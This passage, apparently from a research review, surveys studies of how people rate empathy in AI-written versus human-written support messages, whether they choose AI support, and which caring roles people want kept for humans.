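The second experiment tests this explanation better. Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page, added a picture of a person or a robot, and kept 500 participants. This time the AI label significantly lowered two of the four ratings. Averaged over both kinds of text, quality fell from 3.91 to 3.60 and emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. A weak label therefore probably explains some of the difference between this team's first experiment and other teams' experiments.

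Another explanation is that labels matter more to the person who needs comfort. Yin's and Rubin's participants received replies about their own troubles, while Festor's and Ovsyannikova's judged replies to someone else. A person in distress wants to know whether anyone cares, while an onlooker may notice good phrasing instead.

This can't be the full explanation, because onlookers also give lower ratings to answers they think AI wrote. Ruben and colleagues had 1,454 people each read one medical question and one answer, and imagine that they were the patient. The researchers varied the true author and the stated author independently. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 out of 5 for empathy when participants thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. The physicians' answers averaged 2.58 and 2.33, respectively.

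*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect with a similar design. The study surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, nearly all current or former patients. The replies concerned imaginary requests about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and the seriousness of the problem made no detectable difference.

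The balance between the two effects may differ between recipients and onlookers. With truthful labels, Yin's participants felt equally heard by people and by AI, while onlookers in the other studies still preferred the AI's text. An AI label may lower ratings more when the reply is about your own problem, or good wording may raise them less. To find out, researchers would need to show the same labelled reply to the person it was written for and to an onlooker.

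The way participants saw the replies might also matter. Ovsyannikova's participants compared two at a time, which makes a thin or hurried answer obvious, while Rubin's saw only one. But Ruben's participants also saw only one, and ChatGPT still scored 0.72 higher than the physicians when the replies were truthfully labelled. AI can therefore keep its lead without a direct comparison, at least against busy doctors on Reddit.

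Festor and colleagues suggest two other factors that could have reduced the label effect. They chose the 50 human texts and 50 AI texts that earlier readers had found most human, so nothing in the wording reminded participants of a machine. People may also be getting used to AI. Zhao's replication gives little support to this second explanation, since it came later than Rubin's study and found a larger effect, although the replication was small and its participants were older.

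### How the gain compares with the cost

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Rubin and colleagues asked whether the AI label lowers ratings, while Ovsyannikova and colleagues mainly asked whether AI responses are still rated higher than human ones when people know AI wrote them. The label can lower the ratings of AI responses and still leave them above those of human responses.

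Members of both teams have since co-written a review, *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), that uses meta-analyses (which combine the results of many studies) to examine the two effects. They conclude that readers rate AI's language as more empathic than people's, but find a text less empathic when they think AI wrote it. They add that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate AI's higher or have to wait for a person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* calls the two effects the "AI advantage" and the "AI penalty".

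Four experiments varied the messages' true and stated authors independently, so the sizes of the two effects can be compared. The table shows how much the AI's wording raised ratings on average and how much the AI label lowered them, in points on a 5-point scale.

| Experiment | Rating | Gain from AI's wording | Cost of AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Empathy | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Satisfaction | 0.3 | 0.1 |
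| Festor and colleagues, first | Quality | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Festor and colleagues, second | Quality | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Festor and colleagues, first | Emotional empathy | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Festor and colleagues, second | Emotional empathy | −0.1 | 0.3 |

In the first four rows, the AI label lowers ratings by between about a third and a half of the amount that the AI's wording raises them, so an honestly labelled AI reply is still rated above a human one. In the last two rows, the wording brings no gain, so even a small penalty for the label puts the AI reply below the human one. All of these raters were onlookers or people imagining themselves as the patient. Yin's result suggests that the comparison is less favourable to AI among people who have just described their own problem.

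The gain also depends on who the human writers are. It was largest compared with doctors answering strangers on Reddit, and it might be zero compared with a close friend who writes well.

### What people are marking down

The label effect doesn't come only from the belief that AI lacks empathy. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot label lowered trust by 0.36 points for both kinds of answer, at least as much as it lowered ratings of empathy. Participants also thought the information was of lower quality. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that the AI label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability by almost the same amount (d = 0.27 and 0.28). Some people may have given a medical reply a low mark for empathy because they doubted its accuracy and marked everything down.

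For personal troubles, where there is less to get factually wrong, the belief that empathy is uniquely human is a better explanation. General distrust of AI would presumably also lower the value of replies that show understanding, but the results by component show that Rubin's participants barely penalised those.

Another possible reason, according to the Association for Psychological Science's article, is that people value empathy partly for the effort behind it. A friend who sits through a hard conversation gives up time and energy, which a chatbot doesn't. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the component results well, because understanding someone also takes a person effort. Effort might still matter in cases like Laurie Clarke's, where the length of her therapist's email had seemed to show how much time the therapist had spent on it.

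### When nobody says who wrote it

Most messages come without a label, and in 2023, when Cavalier and colleagues ran their survey, this made patients more receptive to AI-written ones. Patients were about as satisfied with a reply that named no author as with one that named their clinician, probably because they assumed a person had written it. Similarly, in Festor and colleagues' first experiment, AI advice scored almost as high for quality with no label (4.08) as when it was labeled "human" (4.13).

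As more people use AI to write, readers will probably be less ready to assume that a message was written without it. Messages that people write themselves may then seem less caring. Rubin and colleagues asked participants who believed a person had replied to them whether they thought AI had helped. The more they suspected it had, though nobody had suggested this to them, the less empathic and supportive they found the reply.

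The suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings. Someone who found a reply hollow for other reasons might have suspected AI as a result. An experiment could settle this by telling randomly chosen recipients that the sender had used AI. Zhao's replication found a tendency in the same direction, but it was too weak to be statistically reliable, and Zhao wonders whether people now mind less when someone writes a message with AI's help.

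The loss may be greater when the recipient knows the sender. *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts* describes interviews about supportive messages for young people at risk of suicide. When asked how they would feel if AI drafted the messages and their care team approved them, most participants disliked the idea. One compared it to learning that a teacher had used AI for a school recommendation: "wow, it hurt a little bit."

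In the experiments, the supposed human author was a stranger or an imaginary clinician. A stranger's sympathy is pleasant, but the recipient had no reason to expect it. By contrast, a teacher's recommendation is supposed to show what the teacher thinks of the student, and a therapist's email is part of a relationship that therapist and client have both worked on. Ratings of strangers' messages may therefore understate how much people lose when someone close to them turns out to have used AI.

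## Do people choose AI support, and does it help them?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers decided who would get a reply from AI, but outside the laboratory people choose whether to confide in a chatbot. In the four studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht let participants choose between a human and AI. Participants chose a human somewhat more often, but rated the replies higher when they chose AI.

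In the first study, 152 adults imagined themselves in 20 painful situations. In one, they go to tell their father how much they care about him and learn that he has died in his sleep. Each time, they picked one of two decks of cards, labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply that really came from the source they had picked. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o wrote the AI ones. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate qualities such as how empathetic the reply was and whether it comforted them.

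The second study repeated this with 196 students. The third, with 195 students, included both good and bad events and used better human replies, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected from selected writers and crisis volunteers. In the fourth, 148 adults described six situations from their own lives and said who they wanted to answer each one. The researchers then had GPT-4o or another online participant answer up to two of them, and 140 of the adults came back to rate the replies.

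| Study | How often people chose the human | AI's lead for empathy | AI's lead for feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined suffering | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | – |
| 2: the same, with students | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3: better human writers | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4: people's own situations | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, so the large gaps in the first two were probably due in large part to the research assistants' writing.

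The preference for humans was also mild. In the second study, 69% of students chose the human deck in most rounds, 16% chose the AI deck in most, and 14% split their choices evenly. If every student had had the same 57.8% chance of picking the human in each round, the figures would have been about 69%, 18% and 14%. The study therefore gives no sign of a separate group who want empathy from AI. People differed more consistently when the troubles were their own, with 26% choosing AI for most of their six situations, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

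### Why the ratings may flatter AI

Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so the comparison wasn't randomised. Someone might pick the AI deck for a minor upset and the human deck for her father's death, which would make the AI's task easier. Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of AI with the same person's ratings of humans. This accounts for some people rating more generously than others, but not for differences in when they chose each deck. People who never picked AI, including 13 of the 195 students in the third study, didn't rate it.

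Participants also rated how connected they felt to the responder and, from the second study on, how authentic the reply felt. In the first study, AI also scored higher on connection, but Wenger and colleagues report that AI does not robustly outperform high-quality human empathy on either measure. These two ratings come closest to measuring whether participants sensed someone behind the reply, so people who believe that AI feels nothing should be most reluctant to rate it highly on them. The contrast with the other ratings is modest, however, because AI's lead over the better human writers was small on those too.

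AI's advantage was also larger when the reply was meant to express concern than when it was meant to share the person's experience. This fits the label experiments, in which AI-written replies had their weakest results on emotional empathy.

In all four studies, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the human ones, a result that is harder to explain. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or taken a longer or more careful reply as a sign of effort. Either way, it seems unlikely that they kept choosing humans because the human replies appeared to take more effort.

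### How low expectations can help

The belief that AI feels nothing may also make its support easier to accept. Raveendhran and Foulk tested this with 3,341 employed US adults in six experiments, all about minor unpleasant encounters such as a rude remark. They propose that low expectations make people worry less that AI will judge them, and make it easy for AI to exceed what they expected of its empathy.

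In the first experiment, 600 people imagined arriving half an hour late to their job at a university bookstore because of a traffic jam. They heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them, wrote about how it felt, and then heard a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but about half believed it came from a coworker and half from an AI system. Those who believed it came from AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 versus 3.45 out of 5) and less anxious (3.19 versus 3.73, d = 0.57).

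The second experiment added a stranger from a support hotline, because a coworker might gossip. Among its 1,099 participants, anxiety averaged 3.26 with AI, 3.50 with the stranger and 3.59 with the coworker. Fear of judgment followed the same order, although the two human groups did not differ reliably. People seem to worry almost as much about a stranger's opinion of them as about a coworker's.

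Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, found that their participants felt better when they believed a person had replied. The results may differ because the bookstore employee has something to be embarrassed about. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, a short account of the card-deck studies on Springer Nature Communities, gives a similar example. A researcher praises her own paper to her colleagues, a journal rejects it, and she tells ChatGPT about her disappointment because she is hesitant to face them.

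Neither experiment included a group that received no support, and neither measured how anxious people were before the message. The results therefore don't show whether the AI calmed people more or the thought of a human listener kept them tense.

### What happened in live conversations

In the other four experiments, participants wrote about a real encounter of their own and received a reply in real time. In the last three, they rated empathy from 0 to 100, where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected".

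| Experiment | Who really replied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (448 people) | Another participant or GPT-3.5, one message each | Less fear of judgment with AI (1.39 against 1.74 out of 5), but no reliable difference in mood, anxiety or stress |
| 4 (499 people) | GPT-4o for everyone, though half believed it was a hotline worker | AI exceeded expectations by more (72 against 65) |
| 5 (294 people) | As in experiment 4 | AI exceeded expectations by more (59 against 50), and its support seemed more effective (d = 0.33) |
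| 6 (401 people) | Another participant or GPT-4o, in a free conversation | No reliable difference in how effective the support seemed |

AI support showed overall benefits only when both groups got the same kind of support and just the label differed. In experiments 3 and 6, where real people replied, AI support did about as well as human support. Raveendhran and Foulk had expected this in experiment 3 because the quality of the human replies varied so much.

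The paper relies instead on indirect effects. In experiment 3, people who received AI support feared judgment less, and people who feared judgment less were less anxious, so the paper concludes that AI reduced anxiety by reducing fear. But the experiment randomised only who gave the support, not how afraid people were. A person who is calm for some other reason may also worry less about being judged. And if reducing fear did reduce anxiety, something else about the AI must have cancelled out the benefit, since anxiety ended up about the same in both groups. In experiment 6, the indirect effect through exceeded expectations was only just statistically significant.

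Another problem with the second path is that exceeding expectations isn't the same as seeming more empathic. As in the pilot study, participants in experiment 4 expected much less empathy from AI than from humans. A hotline worker who slightly exceeds a very high expectation may still seem more empathic than a chatbot that greatly exceeds a low one. The "hotline worker" was also GPT-4o, and the researchers did not check whether participants believed it was human. Anyone who suspected a trick might have rated it lower.

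The evidence for reduced fear of judgment is stronger, because the effect appeared both with recorded messages and with real people. In experiment 5, participants also said they could express negative emotions more freely to AI. But in all four live experiments, the amount of distress people expressed, measured by counting emotional words, did not reliably differ between AI and humans.

### When people get the partner they didn't choose

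Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated the support people chose from the support they received in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. In two of the three experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, and told them which it was. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

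This time most people chose AI (76%, 70% and 63% in the three experiments). Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think more about being judged than a single reply does. In the first three card-deck studies, nobody could judge the participants, since the events were imaginary and the replies already written. The fourth study fits this explanation less well because strangers did read about people's real lives, though they sent only one message and never chatted with them.

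The two groups of choosers had very different beliefs. The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's d, calculated from paired ratings as in Raveendhran and Foulk's pilot study.

| Expected quality | People who chose AI | People who chose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Human barely ahead (0.06) | Human far ahead (1.40) |
| Not judging | AI far ahead (1.17) | No reliable difference (0.04) |
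| Good advice | AI ahead (0.43) | Human ahead (0.75) |
| Confidentiality | AI ahead (0.51) | Human ahead (0.47) |

How much emotional support people expected best predicted whether they chose AI or a person, followed by how much they expected to be judged. People who chose AI thought it was about as supportive as a person and much safer to talk to.

After the conversation, AI's advantage depended on which partner people had wanted. Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it reported 0.72 points more empathy than those who got a human. People who had wanted a human but got AI rated it about the same as others rated a human partner, though they were a little more satisfied. A language model graded the AI as equally empathic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference was probably in how people took its replies.

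This matters for the card-deck studies, where every rating of AI came from someone who had just chosen it. Some of AI's lead there probably reflects that selection, since people who chose AI may already have liked it more. It's less clear that choosing caused the higher ratings, because getting the preferred partner made no detectable difference to people who talked with a human.

### Why people can avoid AI and still like its replies

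People rate support after reading it, but they choose its source beforehand, based on what they expect. In Shi's study, those expectations were often wrong. After talking to AI, participants found it more supportive than they had predicted (d = 0.91), including those who had wanted a human. People who chose a human and got one found less support than they had predicted (d = 0.38). After talking to a human, participants also thought humans were much less judgmental than they had before (d = 1.02).

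Wrong predictions can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants in the card-deck studies read one reply after another, rated the AI's higher, and still chose the human more often on average. They may have wanted something the ratings didn't measure, such as contact with another person. Curiosity may also have played a part, since there was no penalty for trying both decks.

The kind of trouble might also matter. After a rude remark, someone may mainly want to stop feeling foolish, and an AI with no opinion of her could suit that well, while someone grieving may want a listener who knows what loss is like. This is plausible, but none of these studies compared slights with grief directly. In the fourth card-deck study, people wrote about good and bad moments from work, relationships and personal goals. They chose humans about as often as the people who had imagined tragedies did, so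 severity alone doesn't seem to determine the choice.

The most convincing explanation is that people respond differently to the belief that a chatbot feels nothing. Those worried about judgment see an advantage, because the chatbot can't look down on them, while those who want connection see a drawback, because it can't be fond of them. Shi's two groups of choosers fit this explanation well, although nobody has yet changed these concerns experimentally to see whether people's choices change too.

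### Whether the benefit lasts

Raveendhran and Foulk warn that they studied brief, remote support after minor events, measured its effects immediately and relied on self-reports. Shi's results suggest that people's expectations of AI could also rise quickly with experience. After five minutes with AI, people who had wanted a human found it as supportive as those who chose AI had expected. If AI does well partly because people expect little, this advantage may shrink after a few conversations. People's lower fear of being judged by AI may last longer, because participants found it even less judgmental than they had expected.

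Longer studies of loneliness are less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop in loneliness at around 9%.

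The comparison wasn't entirely even. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. It also cites work in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. But unlike a chatbot, a fellow student can become a friend or introduce someone to other people. A kind reply might therefore help someone on a bad evening without making them less lonely two weeks later.

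Most chatbot users notice little effect on their loneliness. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 Americans, 45% reported no change, 10% said chatbots had made them less lonely and 5% said more lonely. The other 40% had never used one.

### How many people turn to AI for support

In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, Pew puts emotional support at one in five. Other surveys give very different figures:

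- Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with mental health, and almost half of users in severe psychological distress have done so, according to Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*.
- In a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025, 53.6% said they use chatbots to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, as reported in Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*.
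- Almost one in five adolescents in one study use chatbots for mental health advice, reports Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*.
- For adolescents surveyed in England, the figure is nearly 3%, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*.

Much of this variation probably comes from what the surveys asked. Gawel's figures leave out everyone who doesn't use generative AI. "Managing stress" could include asking for a breathing exercise, which involves no empathy. Pew's 10% is the best guide to how many American adults seek emotional support from AI, because Pew surveyed 5,119 people and asked a narrower question.

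### What users believe about it

Young adults seem to use chatbots for support even though many of them think this is harmful. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than help lonely people who use them for support, while 23% said they do more to help. Among all adults, the figures were 39% and 19%.

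The young people who use chatbots for support may not be the ones who disapprove of them. About 20% of under-30s use chatbots this way and 23% think they help with loneliness, so the users could largely be the people who think they help. Young adults are also much more likely than older adults to have an opinion. Among those with an opinion, 32% of under-30s thought chatbots help with loneliness, compared with 26% of people aged 65 and over.

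These questions are about effects, not empathy. The closest evidence on empathy is that Shi's participants who chose AI expected almost as much emotional support from it as from a stranger. They could have expected this without thinking AI had feelings, since Cao and colleagues' interviewees valued chatbots' support but mostly denied that chatbots care. People who turn to AI may differ from others mainly in what they think support requires.

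Frequent use of AI does not by itself seem to make people want its empathy. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that frequent AI users were no more willing than others to choose AI in the card-deck studies. What people use AI for may matter more. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about a randomly assigned type of topic. Before and after the study, they said whether they would choose AI, and separately whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues.

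| Daily topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of personal conversation made people more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in a human, though far more would still choose a human. A month of impersonal conversation changed almost nothing. More people chose AI in Shi's other experiments (63% to 76%), probably because the alternative there was a stranger. In this one, "a human" could mean a friend, a partner or a therapist.

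The shift may be smaller in ordinary life. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, many because they skipped the daily conversations. Those who stayed may have liked talking to ChatGPT more than those who left. Participants also reported what they would choose, not whom they went to.

Some people can't choose between human and AI support. Wenger told Penn State that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. Sandle reports that chatbot use for mental health in England is much higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, and that it adds to other help more than it replaces it.

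## Which caring roles do people want to keep for humans?

Someone who confides in a chatbot may still not want AI to look after her father or decide whether he has an operation. Psychologists have proposed that people compare the mental qualities a role needs with those they think AI has, and resist AI where it falls short. According to this role-fit hypothesis, the belief that AI lacks warmth matters only for jobs that need warmth. Americans, for example, think a doctor should be warm and competent but a manager need not be warm. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people who see AI as competent but cold will object more to an AI doctor than to an AI manager.

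In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people, 500 from each country, about AI working as doctors, care workers, judges, managers, religious workers and journalists. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good person in each job should be. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have each trait. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job.

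The words "at its full potential" make this a question about what AI could become, so someone who thinks today's AI is cold but future AI might be warm could rate AI highly.

### How the match score works

For each person and each job, Dong and colleagues counted the traits on which AI's potential was at least as high as the level the job required. The result is a match score from 0 to 8. Here is how it would work for one woman's view of care workers, with made-up ratings:

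| Trait | A good care worker should be | AI could be | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 90 | 35 | No |
| Sincere | 85 | 50 | No |
| Tolerant | 85 | 85 | Yes |
| Fair | 80 | 75 | No |
| Competent | 85 | 90 | Yes |
| Determined | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| Intelligent | 65 | 95 | Yes |
| Imaginative | 50 | 60 | Yes |

Her score is 5. If she thinks a journalist needs a warmth of only 30, AI's warmth of 35 counts as a match for that job, even though her opinion of AI is the same.

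The score doesn't reflect how far AI falls short. In the example, AI misses the required warmth by 55 points and the required fairness by 5, but each miss lowers the score by one. If the woman raised her rating of how warm AI could be from 35 to 85, her score would still be 5. If she raised her fairness rating from 75 to 80, her score would go up to 6.

For the same reason, we can't tell from the score whether people are worried about a lack of warmth or something else. Two people can both score 5 when one thinks AI is too cold for the job and the other thinks it is too unimaginative. Empathy also isn't among the eight traits. Warmth is the closest, but a person can be warm towards someone without sharing their feelings.

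### A weak pattern in individuals and a strong one in averages

Each matched trait was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, so the expected difference between someone who saw no matches and someone who saw eight is only about eight points. The match score explained 0.4% of the variation in individual fear ratings, which makes it almost useless for predicting how afraid a particular person is.

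Dong and colleagues then averaged the answers for each job in each country, which gave 120 averages. In this analysis, which they had not committed to in advance, the match score explained 40% of the variation in those averages.

Both figures can be right, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. One participant may fear losing her job to AI, and another may simply like to pick high numbers, but such differences largely cancel out across 500 people. If individual fear ratings had a spread of 30 points (an assumed figure), the average of 500 ratings would vary by only about 1.3 points through chance. A tendency too weak to notice in one person could then stand out clearly in the average.

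Part of the 40% also reflects differences between jobs that are similar across many countries. AI judges were among the two most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17. When the researchers accounted for the job, the match score explained about 15%. Because there were only six jobs, some of the pattern could come from other differences between them, such as a judge's power to send someone to prison.

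What people required of a job alone explained 28.5% of the variation in average fear, while AI's rated potential alone explained almost none. Participants rated AI only once on each trait, so their opinion of AI could not explain why they feared it more in one job than in another. But countries with a low opinion of AI's mind were also not generally more afraid of it. The match score still predicted fear after the researchers accounted for both sets of ratings, so comparing AI with the job's requirements does seem to help explain fear.

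Neither analysis shows that a poor match causes fear. Fear of AI may lead people to rate it lower, or a general distrust of science could affect both answers. The survey didn't measure that distrust, or worries about privacy and job losses. It also asked directly about fear, which may have made people report more of it.

In China, Japan and Turkey, a better match was not associated with less fear. People in these countries were also the least afraid, with average fear scores below 53, compared with more than 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Dong and colleagues suggest that the match may matter less where people have little fear to begin with. They also caution that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be chance, and that each country contributes only six averages. National wealth, religiosity and individualism didn't reliably predict fear of AI in any of the six jobs.

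The results for judges are hard to explain if empathy is the main issue. Judging is not usually seen as a caring role, yet people fear AI judges substantially more than the match score predicted. Something outside the eight traits must matter a good deal.

### What people think a relationship with AI should involve

Fearing AI in a caring role is also different from believing it shouldn't have that role. Someone might not fear an AI care worker and still think that old people deserve human company, and some people think AI shouldn't do certain jobs, however capable it is. Studies of relational norms measure these beliefs more directly.

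This research uses a 2021 model by Brian Earp and colleagues that sorts the purposes of relationships into four categories: care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) proposes that all societies have norms for these purposes, although the norms vary between cultures. Care, in this model, means giving or accepting help with a person's basic needs without keeping count of who owes what. Americans expect a lot of it between siblings and much less between a boss and an employee.

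*The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025) predicted that people would resist applying norms of care to AI, especially when caring requires sacrifice. Friends are supposed to look after each other, but on most accounts AI has no needs to meet. This reason applies more to friendship than to professional care, since patients aren't expected to look after their therapists.

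A survey by the same team broadly supports the prediction. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults to imagine the world in ten years and rate how each party should behave in seven relationships, including mental health provider and patient. Some participants read about two humans, others about a human and a superintelligent AI. People tended to resist care and romance between humans and AI, even in relationships where they strongly endorsed them between humans.

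The findings are preliminary, and it is unclear what they mean for therapy. The researchers don't give separate results for care between an AI therapist and a patient. They also asked about care in both directions but don't report the two separately, and a participant who sees no reason to comfort an AI might be happy for it to comfort her. People may also object to a superintelligent AI for reasons that have little to do with feeling.

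In the same survey, participants thought the human should have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly all the relationships, even when the AI was the teacher and the human the student. If they feel the same about AI doctors and human patients, they may want to keep some caring roles for humans so that humans stay in charge.

### Whether AI would notice what is particular about a patient

Patients may also worry that AI will treat them as an average case because it is less able than a human to account for their individual characteristics and circumstances. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni et al., 2019) calls this concern uniqueness neglect. In its experiments, people were less likely to use medical care from AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. This resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique.

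Resistance to the AI disappeared when the researchers described its care as personalised, when participants considered care for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. The first two results are hard to explain if people mainly object that AI doesn't care about patients. Calling a service personalised doesn't give it feelings, and people would presumably want a caring doctor for others too.

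Uniqueness neglect overlaps with cognitive empathy, because understanding a patient includes noticing how she differs from others. It is mainly an alternative to the idea that people want a carer who shares their feelings. But the experiments covered services such as skin cancer screening and implanting a pacemaker, where patients mostly need a correct result. Shared feelings could matter more to someone choosing a bereavement counsellor.

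The resistance was also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments, in which participants chose between two providers on a 7-point scale with a neutral midpoint of 4. When the AI had the better record, average ratings favoured it, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97. Participants preferred a better human over a worse human even more strongly, and the original paper had reported this difference as resistance. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They see resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance.

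People may also prefer doctors to AI because AI seems harder to understand. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people see medical AI as a "black box" but overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. The preference for doctors may therefore come partly from this overestimate.

All of this work predates ChatGPT, and people may worry less about uniqueness neglect when a system responds to what they tell it. The chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed saw it as a sign of understanding when the chatbot remembered details and asked perceptive questions. But in the 2026 German study, many kidney patients still worried that AI could not provide individualised care. They were considering a model that calculates risk, so the concern may depend more on the kind of system than on whether the study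 came before or after ChatGPT.

### Who should decide about a risky operation

Some caring roles involve life-and-death decisions, and people may object to AI making those whether or not they want comfort from it. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies. In the medical ones, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate.

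Participants found it more acceptable for the doctor to make the decision than for HealthComp to make it, even when Jason recovered fully. When he died, they rated the doctor 2.81 out of 5 and HealthComp 1.91. In a separate study in which he recovered, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71.

Bigman and Gray also tested whether perceptions of the machine's mind could statistically account for the gap. Both agency and experience did in the study where Jason died, but only agency did in the study where he recovered. Only the first study told participants that HealthComp was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have drawn their attention to feeling. However, a study about a military drone strike found a role for both dimensions without any such wording. In the two studies of the operation, doubts about whether the machine could think explained the gap more consistently than doubts about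 whether it could feel.

In another study, Bigman and Gray tried to change how much feeling people saw in the machine, a more direct test than comparing ratings. Some participants heard HealthComp say in an expressive voice that it had emotions, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but participants found the decision hardly more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29, not a reliable difference). This is only weak evidence against the empathy explanation, because even the expressive machine scored far below the doctor in the other medical studies, who was rated about 4 for experience. Bigman and Gray also suspect that a machine claiming emotions unsettled people.

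Success rates made a large difference when people compared HealthComp and Dr. Jones directly. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did when HealthComp's rate was 95%. When participants judged just one of them, a higher success rate made no reliable difference.

HealthComp was a "statistics-based computer system", and today's readers might imagine something more capable. Four later studies, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), suggest that distrust of AI in moral matters has nevertheless persisted. The studies tested 2,604 people's reactions to advice on moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants were more averse to AI advisers than to human ones. Even those who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than they would with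 a human adviser.

They also expected AI to be utilitarian, which means choosing whatever does the most good overall. These studies were about advisers, not doctors or nurses, but a patient with the same expectation might worry that an AI doctor would give her bed to someone with a better chance of recovery. She would be objecting that the AI isn't on her side, which is close to saying it lacks motivational empathy, although she could think the same of a human hospital manager, who does have feelings.

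### What caregivers think of particular tasks

A role such as nursing combines many tasks, and people may want humans for only some of them. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) asked 298 people with experience of healthcare work, or links to it, to judge four robots from short videos. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Mexico or Chile. The table shows their average ratings out of 7.

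| Robot's task | Ethics, US | Ethics, Mexico and Chile | Overall, US | Overall, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 6.11 | 6.21 | 5.84 | 6.21 |
| Lifting patients into bed | 5.82 | 6.15 | 5.46 | 6.10 |
| Monitoring vital signs | 5.85 | 6.07 | 5.73 | 6.09 |
| Helping patients walk | 6.16 | 6.45 | 6.07 | 6.59 |

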